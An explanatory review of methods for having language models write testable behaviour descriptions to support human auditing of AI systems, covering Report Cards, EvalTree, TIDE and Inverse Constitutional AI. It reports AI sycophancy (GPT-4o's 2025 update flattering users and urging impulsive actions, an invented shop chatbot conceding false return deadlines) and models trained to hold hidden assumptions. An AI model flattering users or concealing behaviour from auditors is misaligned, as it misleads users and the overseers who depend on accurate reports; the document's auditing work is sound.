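# Generating behaviour specifications with language models: how model-written descriptions can support human auditing of AI systems

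## Behaviour descriptions written by models, and the ways to test them

A behaviour description states in ordinary language what an AI model tends to do and under what conditions, for example "The model apologises before it refuses". Since at least 2022, researchers have used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write these descriptions. One model, the describer, reads output from another model, the target, and drafts statements about how the target behaves. A model can also describe itself from its own output. A human auditor, who may work for the developer, a government institute or a customer, then accepts, corrects or rejects the draft.

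An auditor wants some idea of how the target will act in situations nobody has tried yet. A test score helps little with this, since a score of 90% doesn't show which cases make up the other 10%. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, studied statements that describe the pattern of a system's outputs for some group of cases without explaining the pattern, for example that a filter wrongly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time. In experiments with 225 participants, who sorted reviews, satellite images or birds, the descriptions could raise accuracy because people corrected the AI where they knew it to be weak and relied on it more elsewhere. The effect depended on the task, since knowing that the AI is often wrong helps little if the person doesn't know the right answer either.

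In Cabrera and colleagues' scheme, developers find and check the descriptions themselves, which gets hard when the record is long. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of evaluation runs as 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task, where a token is a word or part of one. At three words to four tokens and 250 words a minute, reading 100 million tokens would take about 5,000 hours. An auditor should read a sample instead, but a few dozen transcripts will mostly show what the target does often.

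### What a model does and what it should do

Developers publish documents on how their models ought to behave, under names such as "constitution" or "model spec". These rules are easy to confuse with descriptions of how a model actually behaves, since both consist of sentences like "the assistant does not flatter". In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of what was true or useful. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged this behaviour, so anyone who had read only the rules would have expected the opposite.

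In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models of that generation followed their developers' rules. They wrote test prompts for each rule and had the developer's own model judge whether the answers complied. The average compliance rate was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

Some of the shortfall came from the wording of the rules. One OpenAI rule tells the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. The judging models marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR can prevent imminent harm. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a badly specified rule. A description of behaviour can go wrong in the same way, because a judge has to work from its wording.

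A behaviour specification is a description precise enough that someone else can test whether it holds. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) gives "Model A uses '|' more often" as an example of a description that is testable but too narrow to be very informative, and "Model A produces better responses" as one that is too broad to act on.

### The procedure, with an invented example

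Most methods for producing descriptions with a model have four steps: collecting outputs, having a model propose descriptions, testing them, and letting a person decide. Suppose an auditor has to find out how the support chatbot of an online kitchen appliance shop behaves.

The auditor starts with 40,000 logged conversations, drops the incomplete ones, and sets aside a quarter of the rest, hidden from the describer. These are for a held-out test, which checks a description against outputs that weren't used to write it. Anything missing from the logs will also be missing from the descriptions. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) therefore advise auditors to oversample rare but serious cases, such as the few conversations in which a user is in a mental health crisis. The auditor can also write new prompts to fill gaps.

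The describer then proposes candidate descriptions. This approach goes back to Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), who wanted short statements of how two collections of text differ. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, their describer was GPT-3, which could take in only about 2,000 tokens, so they showed it five samples from each collection at a time and gathered 60 candidate statements. A second model then scored every candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, by checking whether the statement fitted the text from the collection it was meant to describe better than it fitted the other text. On 54 tasks with known answers, a smaller GPT-3 without training or scoring came close to the human description 7% of the time. Training and scoring together raised that to 61%, and the largest model reached 76%. Describers now read far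 more at once, and some, known as investigators, question the target over many turns before they write anything. Proposals are still easy to generate, but many are bad, so something other than the describer has to sort them.

The shop's describer reads 60 conversations and returns twelve sentences. One of them is "The chatbot agrees with customers who are wrong."

A behaviour description that mentions customers being wrong sounds like a finding, but nobody can test it until it specifies what they are wrong about. A customer can be mistaken about the deadline for returns, why a kettle leaks or, arguably, whether a toaster is ugly. The auditor picks deadlines because they are the only one of the three with a document that settles the matter.

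The word "agrees" is also unclear. A chatbot that says "I understand how annoying that is" may seem to agree with the user, but it concedes nothing about the return deadline. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user expresses a belief or preference, the reply moves towards it, and as a result the reply is less accurate or omits a correction the user needed. Sympathy alone doesn't meet the last condition, but starting to process a late return can meet it even if the chatbot never says it agrees. The auditor decides to count both open confirmation and silent compliance.

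A test also has to establish what the chatbot would have said without the customer's claim. If it would have given 60 days for any deadline, the customer's claim of 60 days changed nothing, and the fault is ignorance. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asks each question with no opinion attached, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. The correct opinion is needed because a model can score well on sycophancy by ignoring every opinion. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

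Finally the auditor has to fix how the customer makes the claim. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that sycophancy tests each settle on some number of turns and some wording for the user's objection, and that choices of this kind shift the measured result. After all this the sentence reads:

> When a customer's opening message states, just once, a returns deadline longer than the shop's policy allows, the chatbot often confirms that deadline or starts the return as if it were right. This happens even in cases where the chatbot gives the correct deadline to a customer who simply asks.

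The auditor still has to measure how often "often" is, and so writes questions about 200 products. Asked plainly, the chatbot gives the right deadline for 188 of them, and it nearly always stays right when the customer states the correct one. When the customer claims a longer deadline for those 188, the chatbot goes along in 71 cases, or 38%. When the customer claims a shorter one, it goes along in only 9. The original sentence was therefore partly false, because the chatbot gives way to customers who are wrong in their own favour but mostly corrects those who are wrong in the other direction.

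In the last step, a human auditor reads the 71 cases and finds six in which the customer was right, because the shop had extended some deadlines for Christmas after the answer key was written. That leaves 65 of 182, or 36%. The shop has to decide whether that rate is a problem or acceptable generosity. Auditors can be tempted to only glance at the draft, and would then miss errors like these six. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, found that auditors frequently accepted model-written assessments and reports with little change.

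### False descriptions and missed behaviours

A list of descriptions can include false ones, which attribute to the target something it doesn't do, or doesn't do under the stated conditions. The list can also miss important behaviours. Testing the descriptions can expose the false ones but not the missed behaviours, because the tests start from what is already on the list.

Even if the shop's other eleven sentences are all accurate, they can omit the behaviour it most needs to know about. Suppose the chatbot does greet people by first name and often uses bullet points, as the list says, but also reads out a customer's home address to anyone who quotes the order number. If this happened in three of the 40,000 conversations and in none of the 60 that the describer read, the shop would not learn about it from the list.

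Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a version of it that had been trained further to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Using two methods, they found that the altered model wrote shorter, less detailed answers and occasionally broke down. These differences were real side effects of the training. Neither method detected the assumption about gender, and a later check showed that the model had never voiced it in the collected conversations. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o. Its behavioural tests "generally looked good", but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers had reported that it felt slightly off.

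An auditor can calculate the risk of missing a behaviour that somebody has already named. If the behaviour occurs in 5% of transcripts and a reader catches it four times in five, each transcript has a 4% chance of producing a catch, and the chance that 75 transcripts in a row produce none is 0.96^75, a little under 5%. Mohl and colleagues, who were looking for flaws in tests of AI agents, also arrive at about 75 clean transcripts for human readers, and at about 120 for a model that catches only half of cases. If the behaviour occurs once in a thousand transcripts, human readers need roughly 3,700 clean transcripts for the same confidence. Auditors can't do this calculation for behaviours nobody has named. For those, they can at best provide a record of what the audit tried, which practitioners interviewed by Park and colleagues also asked for.

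### Four kinds of check

The most direct check is to have people read a set of outputs, mark where the described behaviour occurs, and compare their marks with the model's. Dubois and colleagues recommend that the labellers not see the model's verdicts first, that several people label anything subjective, and that the set include outputs in which the model found nothing, because that is where its misses are. Human labels are expensive, so auditors often use a small set to decide whether a model may label the rest. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) had 17,930 conversational turns to code. One model failed on two rare categories, both of which depended on whether an idea had come from the human or the chatbot, so those categories were given to a stronger model that passed.

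A good description should also predict outputs that the describer never saw. If the shop's 60 conversations all dated from December, "the chatbot brings up Christmas delivery" would fit them well but fail on the conversations held in reserve. This check is good at removing sentences that only retell the sample, but trivial sentences such as "the chatbot answers in English" pass it easily, and a reserve drawn from the same logs has the same gaps as the sample.

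Researchers can test a describer by deliberately training a behaviour into a model and checking whether the describer, which hasn't been told about the behaviour, lists it. Because they know the answer in advance, this is the only one of the four checks that counts misses directly. The benchmark AuditBench applies it on a larger scale. Someone still has to judge whether a description matches the known answer. Zhong and colleagues, who used human-written descriptions as the answers, graded matches by hand on four levels. They put "people needs shelter" for "there is an earthquake" on the third level, because the two are correlated but differ in meaning. A harder question is whether planted behaviours resemble those that arise by accident, which may be fainter or more entangled with the model's other behaviour.

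In the last check, a second model, the judge, reads each output and decides whether it shows the described behaviour. A judge can read all 40,000 conversations, which is why nearly everyone uses one somewhere. It gives fluent reasons for its verdicts, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that such outputs often look coherent and plausible even when they are wrong. A judge's accuracy on one task also does not establish that it will be accurate on another. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing long agent runs, applies similar caution to the tool's own output, noting that agreement on the labels for each phase of a run does not establish that the accompanying model-written prose is correct.

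### Circularity

A check is circular when the checker shares the errors of the thing it checks, so its approval adds little evidence. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top ten results, BM25 would get a perfect score, but the score would not be credible.

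The loop is harder to see with language models, because the describer, the judge and the target may have different names but have learned the same mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a GPT model grading another GPT model's clinical text and giving high marks to errors that neither can detect. In the shop example, the chatbot and the judge might both have learned, wrongly, that the law grants 60 days for any return. When a customer claims 60 days, the chatbot would agree, the judge would mark the answer correct, and the sycophancy rate would come out near zero. Running the judge again, or on ten times as many conversations, would only make the wrong rate look more reliable. Giving the judge the shop's actual policy would help, since the policy doesn't come from either model.

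Shared error differs from self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs or those of related models higher than they deserve, though the two can occur together. Circularity can also affect checks that don't openly rely on a second model. It affects a held-out test if a model decides whether the prediction came true, a planted-behaviour test if a model decides whether the description matches the key, and human labels if the labellers see the model's answer before giving their own.

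## Report Cards: a written summary of one model's abilities

An auditor who wants to know how good a model is at physics can look up its test score or read through its answers. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui et al., 2024) introduced an option in between, in which a describer reads the answers and writes a card of about ten short entries on the target's strengths and weaknesses in one subject. The physics card for Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, listed a good understanding of Newton's laws as a strength and misidentifying action-reaction pairs as a weakness.

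The cards describe models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, so their content is out of date. The tests of the cards are still worth studying because Yang and colleagues tried to measure separately whether a card fits one model better than another, whether it describes the model's ability accurately, and whether people find it useful.

### How the describer writes a card

The obvious way to write a card is to show the describer every question and answer at once. Yang and colleagues found that this tended to produce overly general summaries. Their own method, PRESS (Progressive Refinement for Effective Skill Summarization), goes through the answers in batches:

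1. The describer, in most of their experiments Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives a small batch of questions with the target's answers, along with a starting list of aspects to look at. It writes a first card.
2. It receives another batch and writes a temporary card about that batch alone.
3. If the two cards together stay under a length limit, the program simply joins them. Otherwise the describer merges them into one.
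4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

When the describer reads only a few answers at a time, it can pick up details that it would miss among hundreds. But as the algorithm is written, the describer merges two cards without rechecking the answers they describe. A wrong remark in an early card can therefore remain in the final one, and the describer can drop a correct remark about a rare mistake when it shortens the text.

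Yang and colleagues compared PRESS with the all-at-once method on four exam topics. PRESS did better on most of them in both the matching test and the ranking test described below, and its last round beat its first on all four.

Report Cards includes an example of a card entry that correctly describes the model's performance on a question the describer hadn't seen. The question was how many ways there are to choose three playing cards of different suits from a deck. There are 4 ways to choose the three suits and 13 cards in each, so the answer is 4 × 13³ = 8,788. Llama 3 8B calculated 13 × 12 × 11 = 1,716, as if all three cards came from the same suit. Its report card had described it as struggling with combinatorial concepts. The error fits that description, but "struggling" could mean that the model gets 30% of such questions wrong or 80%, so the entry isn't yet a behaviour specification.

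### Matching answers to cards

The first test measures what Yang and colleagues call specificity, which is whether a reader can use two cards to tell two models apart. A card that would fit any model ("good at simple problems, weaker on hard ones") is of little use to an auditor. In the test, both models answer the same short quiz. A third model, the guesser, receives the quiz, both sets of answers and both cards, and has to match each card to a set of answers.

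There are only two ways to pair two cards with two sets of answers, so blind guessing is right 50% of the time. The order of the cards and the answers varies, because otherwise a guesser could score well without reading anything by always pairing the first card with the first set of answers.

Suppose that model B solves every problem, model A solves every problem except those about combinatorics, and their cards describe this perfectly. One question in five is about combinatorics, and each quiz has three questions. The chance that a quiz contains no combinatorics is 0.8³, or 51%. In those quizzes both models get everything right, so the guesser can only guess at random. In the other 49% it always succeeds. Its accuracy is 49% plus half of 51%, or about 74%, even though neither card contains an error. With ten questions per quiz it would be about 95%. A matching score therefore depends on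 quiz length and on how different the two models are, as well as on the cards.

Yang and colleagues ran 8,640 trials per topic, using three-question quizzes, nine targets and Llama 3.1 405B as the guesser. Seven topics came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two came from a set of Anthropic-written questions about AI risk. One of these is about whether a model consents to changes that would make it less helpful, harmless and honest, and the other is about whether it prefers a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The last topic was a private collection of Chinese sentences with grammar mistakes to correct.

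They compared the cards with two simpler methods. In the first, the guesser saw a few sample answers from each model, usually four, instead of the cards. The second replaced the guesser with a fixed rule, which assigned the better set of quiz answers to the model with the higher overall score and broke ties at random.

| Topic | Report cards | Sample answers | Stronger-model rule |
|---|---|---|---|
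| High school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High school chemistry | 71% | 59% | 70% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| High school world history | 62% | 61% | 61% |
| Machine learning | 66% | 63% | 65% |
| College mathematics | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| Consent to harmful changes | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Smaller reward now | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Chinese grammar | 78% | 82% | – |

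On the exam topics, the cards do at least as well as the sample answers, and much better in physics and chemistry. They beat the stronger-model rule by at most three points, and a lead of one point could be noise, since with 8,640 trials each figure has a standard error of about half a point. The guesser seems to have learned mostly which model was better overall from an exam card, and a single score would show that too. But the rule uses the answer key to mark the quiz, while the guesser had to work out which physics answers were right, so a guesser that was better at physics might have learned more from the same cards.

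The cards beat the rule by about 20 points on the two AI risk topics, where a model's behaviour has less to do with how strong it is. The sample answers did even better on these topics, but Yang and colleagues suspected that the guesser was recognising how the models write.

### How writing style gives a model away

A mathematics card could contain one accurate entry, "opens with 'Certainly!' and puts headings in bold", and nine invented ones about algebra and geometry. A guesser could use the accurate entry to match the card to the model's answers nearly every time. The card would pass the specificity test but mislead readers about the model's mathematical ability.

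Chat models differ enough in style that a classifier can tell them apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for chance. It still reached 88.9% when they removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, and 73.1% when they kept only formatting such as bold text and bullet points. They also had ChatGPT compare answers from pairs of models and summarise the differences. The summaries describe ChatGPT's answers as detailed, with frequent headings, and Claude's as concise, with plain lists. Such descriptions could help a lot in a matching test without showing whether either model can solve an equation.

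To find out how much style had helped, Yang and colleagues removed it from the quiz answers. On the exam topics, they had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each answer. On the AI risk questions, paraphrasing wasn't enough because the models kept using phrases like "As an AI language model", so they kept only the option the model had chosen and deleted its reasoning. The cards then gave the highest matching accuracy, while accuracy with sample answers fell much further. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards capture substance.

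The evidence is better for the AI risk topics than for the exams, because a bare choice between A and B has no style left in it, whereas a paraphrase may still have some. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 91.4% of the time on paraphrased texts and 58.1% of the time even on one-paragraph summaries. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023), however, reports that paraphrasing changes style far more than content, pulls a text towards the paraphraser's own style and causes classifiers to name the wrong author. The results probably differ partly because Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on paraphrased texts, so it could learn whatever traces of style remained. Yang and colleagues' guesser had no such training and probably missed many of these traces.

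The comparison may also have put the sample answers at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues describe rewriting only the quiz answers. If the samples kept their original wording, the guesser had to match them against rewritten text, which would lower its accuracy even where the samples contained useful information about ability.

For some audits, removing style also removes part of what the auditor is looking for. The card for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on consent to harmful changes mentions that the model stays respectful and often explains its refusals. An auditor cannot check this description of behaviour if everything except the chosen option has been deleted.

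### Rankings from cards and rankings from answers

A card can be specific but wrong about a model's ability, so Yang and colleagues also tested what they call faithfulness. They ranked the models once by their answers and once by their cards, then compared the two rankings.

Both rankings use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players gain points for a win, lose them for a defeat, and earn more for beating a stronger opponent. In the ranking from answers, two models face the same question, and the one that matches the answer key wins. In the ranking from cards, a judge, GPT-4o mini, reads two models' cards and picks the winner. Yang and colleagues then calculated R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that a straight-line fit to the other explains. An R² of 1 would mean the card ratings predict the answer ratings perfectly.

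Ratings from the cards had the highest R² on both the exam topics and Chinese grammar. They beat the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer to all sorts of questions. With the same number of comparisons, they also beat ratings from a judge that saw a few sample answers instead of each card.

But a ranking reduces the whole card to one number. If a model is good at optics and bad at circuits, and the describer writes the reverse, the judge would probably still rank the model in the middle, and R² would hardly change. The test can show that a card is about as favourable as it should be, but it doesn't check each entry, and an auditor deciding whether to use the model for circuits needs the individual entries to be right.

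The Chinese grammar results also have a circularity problem. A sentence can be corrected in more than one way, so a model judge picked the winners in the ranking from answers as well as in the ranking from cards. If the judge favours corrections that rewrite more of the sentence than necessary, and also favours cards that describe such rewriting, both rankings shift in the same direction and R² stays high. GPT-4o mini was also one of the models in the faithfulness experiments. The exam topics largely avoid the circularity because the answer key decides which model wins.

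### Ratings by people

Yang and colleagues point out that the guesser and the judge, which are both language models, might do well with a card that no person could read, such as one written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. So they asked 18 volunteers who knew the subjects to rate the cards. Each volunteer saw a question, the target's answer and an excerpt from its card, and scored the excerpt from 1 to 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity. The 230 ratings averaged above 4 on all three. Excerpts on the exam topics scored lower for relevance and informativeness than those on AI risk. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of questions in the exams.

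These ratings show that people found the cards readable and to the point. They are weak evidence that the cards are accurate, because a volunteer who sees one answer can't tell whether the target usually behaves that way. If the excerpt reads "makes errors with inclined planes" and the answer contains such an error, the excerpt looks relevant whether the target makes that error every time or once in fifty. Mixing in excerpts from another model's card would show how much of a rating of 4 comes from good writing alone.

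Yang and colleagues also gave the volunteers' instructions to language models, to see whether models could do the rating instead. The models' ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with the volunteers', and adding examples of human ratings to the prompt made no significant difference. This may be partly because most of the human ratings were 4 or 5. With so little variation, even one-point disagreements lower the correlation a lot. Either way, the result doesn't support replacing the volunteers with a model.

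### Later methods

Later researchers still produce a readable profile of one model, but several no longer let the describer decide how good the model is. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, tie every described weakness to a set of scored questions. A language model first labels each question with the ability it requires. Software then groups similar labels into a tree that runs from broad abilities to narrow ones, and a model names each branch. A statistical test identifies the branches where the target's accuracy is significantly below a threshold set by the user. EvalTree lists a broad branch such as "algebra" only if its larger sub-branches are also weak, because otherwise the weakness may be limited to one of them, such as abstract algebra.

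With this method, an auditor can see that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems on combinations and arrangements in a mathematics benchmark, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric figures. Anyone can check these percentages against the questions. Some listed weaknesses may still be due to chance, because the method runs many tests and doesn't correct for how many it runs. Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for this when choosing the threshold.

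They also tested whether each method missed weaknesses, which none of the three Report Cards tests measures directly. Much as in a planted-behaviour test, they invented scores for an imaginary model that did worse on certain abilities, then checked whether each method identified those abilities.

*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises EvalTree for grouping questions by similar meaning, since the target's mistakes may follow a different pattern. In TIDE, a language model suggests several ways to split the questions and sorts them into groups without seeing the target's answers. The method then uses the target's scores to choose which split to keep. Suppose the target gets 5 of 10 questions right. If the questions are split into history and economics, it still gets about half of each group right, so the split doesn't help explain its mistakes. If they are split by whether they need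 a calculation, it gets 4 of 5 right in one group and 1 of 5 in the other. This reduces the variance of the scores within the groups from 0.25 to 0.16, so the method chooses the second split. With several models, it also favours splits that show the differences between them.

Chen and colleagues split 3,000 questions per benchmark in half, built their trees on one half and tested them on the other. Across five models and four benchmarks, the correlation between the two halves' rankings of weak areas ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. For EvalTree, it ranged from −0.87 to 1.00. In one narrow area, market reasoning in microeconomics, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-5.4 scored 83.3%. A score of 83.3% could be 5 right answers out of 6 or 15 out of 18, so the gap may rest on very few questions.

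Both methods need a score for every question, and they find where a model does badly without describing what it does there, so they wouldn't produce an entry like the one about Claude's polite refusals. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) keeps the written report. It prompts one model to write a long analysis of another model's strengths and limitations and to cite specific groups of test tasks by number, so that a reader who doubts a claim can look up the tasks behind it.

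## Inverse Constitutional AI: recovering written rules from choices

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices. A person, called an annotator, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Thousands of these choices go into training or into leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. The records, called preference data, show which answer won but not why. If annotators tend to favour long answers, a model trained on their choices may learn to pad its answers, even though the data doesn't record length as a reason for any choice.

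In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model write down the missing reasons. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022 in which a model judges answers by the principles in a written constitution. Findeis and colleagues instead start with the judgements and recover the principles. These are worded like a developer's rules, for example "select the more polite output", but they are behaviour descriptions because they describe how an annotator chose. The annotator can also be a model, so an auditor could use the method to describe a model judge.

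### The objective

Findeis and colleagues count a list of principles as good if a model that reads it makes the same choices as the original annotators. They write the problem as:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c)) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here c is a list of principles, |c| is the number of principles in it, and n is the largest number allowed. The original choices are p_o. M is the language model that acts as the judge, and p_M(c) are the choices M makes on the same pairs when given c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match, and "arg max" means the list with the highest agreement. If the judge picks the annotator's preferred answer in 7 of 10 pairs, agreement is 70%, compared with about 50% if it chose at random.

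Without the limit n, the list could contain a separate rule for every pair, which would reproduce the choices without explaining them. The score also depends on the judge, M, so a list that scores well with one judge may not with another.

No program can try every possible list of sentences. The method looks for a good one in five steps:

1. Generate: a describer sees one pair and the annotator's choice, and proposes several principles that could explain it. This repeats for every pair.
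2. Cluster: software groups principles with similar meanings, since many pairs produce nearly the same one.
3. Sample: the program picks one principle at random from each group.
4. Test: a model applies each remaining principle to each pair and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. Filter: the program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, which was five in most of the experiments.

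Suppose a principle applies to 40 of 65 pairs and is right on 27 and wrong on 13. It scores 27 − 13 = 14. A principle that applies to 8 pairs and is right on all of them scores 8, so the ranking favours broad tendencies over reliable but narrow ones.

### Results from 2024

The experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Findeis and colleagues first invented sets of 30 pairs, each built from three known principles. They then turned to AlpacaEval, a collection of human choices between chatbot answers, using 65 pairs to write the list and 65 others to test it. They also reversed some choices to see whether the method could describe an annotator who preferred what the judge would normally reject.

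| Choices to reproduce | Judge | Agreement without principles | Agreement with recovered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| The same choices, reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| Human choices from AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| The same choices, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |

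The arbitrary tastes are the best evidence for the method because a judge can't guess from general knowledge that an annotator prefers cats. However, the judge was tested on the same 30 pairs that the describer had read. When Findeis and colleagues replaced steps 4 and 5 with a random selection of principles, agreement on these pairs fell from 87% to 52%.

The principles didn't raise agreement on the ordinary human choices. GPT-4o already matched most of the annotators' preferences without them, so an auditor who saw only the 68% agreement would wrongly credit the principles for it.

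The 66% on the reversed human choices should be compared with the 72% that Findeis and colleagues got after flipping all of GPT-4o's ordinary choices. They suggest that a few contrary principles may be enough to make the model act as an opposite persona, even on pairs that the principles don't cover. If so, part of the 66% comes from a general hint to pick the worse answer.

### Two rules that fit the same ten pairs

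Suppose the kitchen appliance shop asks an employee to choose between two chatbot answers in ten conversations. The employee picks the longer, more detailed answer in eight of them and the shorter, less detailed one in the other two. The describer proposes "prefers longer answers" and "prefers more detailed answers". Each rule matches eight of the ten choices, so each has 80% agreement. Nobody can tell from these pairs which rule is better, because the longer answer is always the more detailed one.

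The shop needs new pairs in which length and detail come apart. Suppose a customer asks how to descale a kettle:

| Answer A | Answer B | "Longer" predicts | "More detailed" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 words that repeat one instruction | 50 words with the amount of vinegar, the waiting time and how to rinse | A | B |
| 80 words of general advice | 80 words with amounts and times | Neither | B |
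| 120 words with the same facts as B, padded | 60 words | A | Neither |

If the employee sees 20 pairs like the one in the first row and picks B in 17, "prefers longer answers" matches 15% of the choices and "prefers more detailed answers" matches 85%. The shop can then drop the rule about length, but a dislike of repetition would explain the 17 choices just as well. Pairs like the one in the third row would help distinguish the two remaining explanations, since someone who dislikes repetition should pick B there, while someone who only cares about detail has no reason to prefer either answer.

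High agreement doesn't show that a rule caused the choices. The employee might have been looking only for the shop's phone number, which the detailed answers happened to include. To test whether detail matters, the shop would have to add or remove detail while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the choice changes. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show causality and that several quite different lists of rules may fit the same choices equally well.

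One case study in Inverse Constitutional AI used 30 pairs of answers from PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people from many countries. In every pair, people born in one region had preferred the model Mistral 7B to another model. The recovered lists favoured concise answers and raised agreement from 58% to 77%. But because Mistral 7B won all 30 pairs, any trait typical of its answers would fit the choices, such as a common opening phrase, even if no annotator had noticed it.

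In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found two different lists that fit real data almost equally well. They ran the method on PRISM with DeepSeek V3.1 and with GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek's list included showing understanding of the user's concern and focusing on relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. Agreement on new pairs was 65.7% for the first list and 66.0% for the second, a difference of about one pair in 400. They picked this example because the scores were so close, so it doesn't show how often different lists fit equally well.

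### Attempts to improve the principles

The describer works from one pair at a time, so it can produce rules that hardly apply to any other pair. Henneking and Beger (2025) ran the method in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, and one of the principles was to select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Later steps can discard such a rule but can't rewrite it, and the random choice in step 3 may keep it in place of a better one from the same group.

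One attempted improvement asks the describer for more general principles and takes the most central principle from each group. A second groups the pairs by how the two answers differ in content, style or sentiment before any principles are written, then shows the describer three similar pairs at once. On pairs with a clear difference in quality, agreement rose from 71.2% with the original method to 73.8% with the first change and 76.2% with the second. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, where the two answers often differ only subtly, agreement was between 60.5% and 60.8% for all three versions.

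A list of sensible principles can still leave the choice open, for example when one principle favours detail and another favours brevity. To measure how much this affects the result, Clifford and colleagues, who include Findeis, applied the same lists in two ways, once with a model judge that read the whole list and once by counting how many principles favoured each answer. The two methods picked the same answer in only 73% of new pairs. The judge matched the annotators somewhat more often, 64.5% of the time against 60.7%, but Clifford and colleagues point out that it can fill gaps in the list with its own preferences.

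Their refinement, ICAI+, tests candidate principles early on a small sample and discards the weak ones. For each middling candidate, it shows the describer the pairs on which the principle succeeded and failed, and asks for a rewrite. The new principles often contain conditions, such as preferring "concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity", which makes them more like behaviour specifications. With these principles, the judge and the vote count agreed on 78% of pairs and were almost equally accurate, at 65.5% and 64.6%.

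ICAI+ did little to increase agreement between models about which answer a principle favours. When two models both judged that one of the original principles applied to a pair, they agreed on the favoured answer 72% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model judged twice. With ICAI+, two models agreed 73% of the time. An auditor who switches judges may therefore get different results from the same principle.

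### Familiar rules

The describer has to explain every choice it sees, and it will probably produce a plausible explanation even for an annotator who clicked at random. Its tendency to favour plausible explanations is often useful. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Brown's small classes and its earlier place in the alphabet both fit the choice, but the small classes are a more likely reason. If an annotator does have an odd habit, though, the same tendency can lead the describer to miss it.

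Testing removes many wrong guesses, but some pass by chance. If an annotator chooses at random on 65 pairs, a principle that applies to all of them still has about a 7% chance of matching at least 39 choices (60%), so around seven out of 100 unrelated principles would match that many. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, counting the votes of the original method's principles reproduced 69.5% of the choices used to select the principles but only 60.7% of new ones.

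The judge can also bring in familiar preferences. As a control, Henneking and Beger gave it unrelated principles, such as preferring cats to dogs. On the harmlessness data, it still matched 56.6% of the annotators' choices, against 60.65% with the principles recovered by the original method. They treat 56.6% as close to chance, but with 500 test pairs, chance would rarely produce a result that far above 50%, so the judge was probably applying its own standard of harm. The recovered principles raised agreement by only about four points over the unrelated ones. Before accepting a recovered list, an auditor should ask how often the judge matches the annotators when given no principles and when given unrelated ones.

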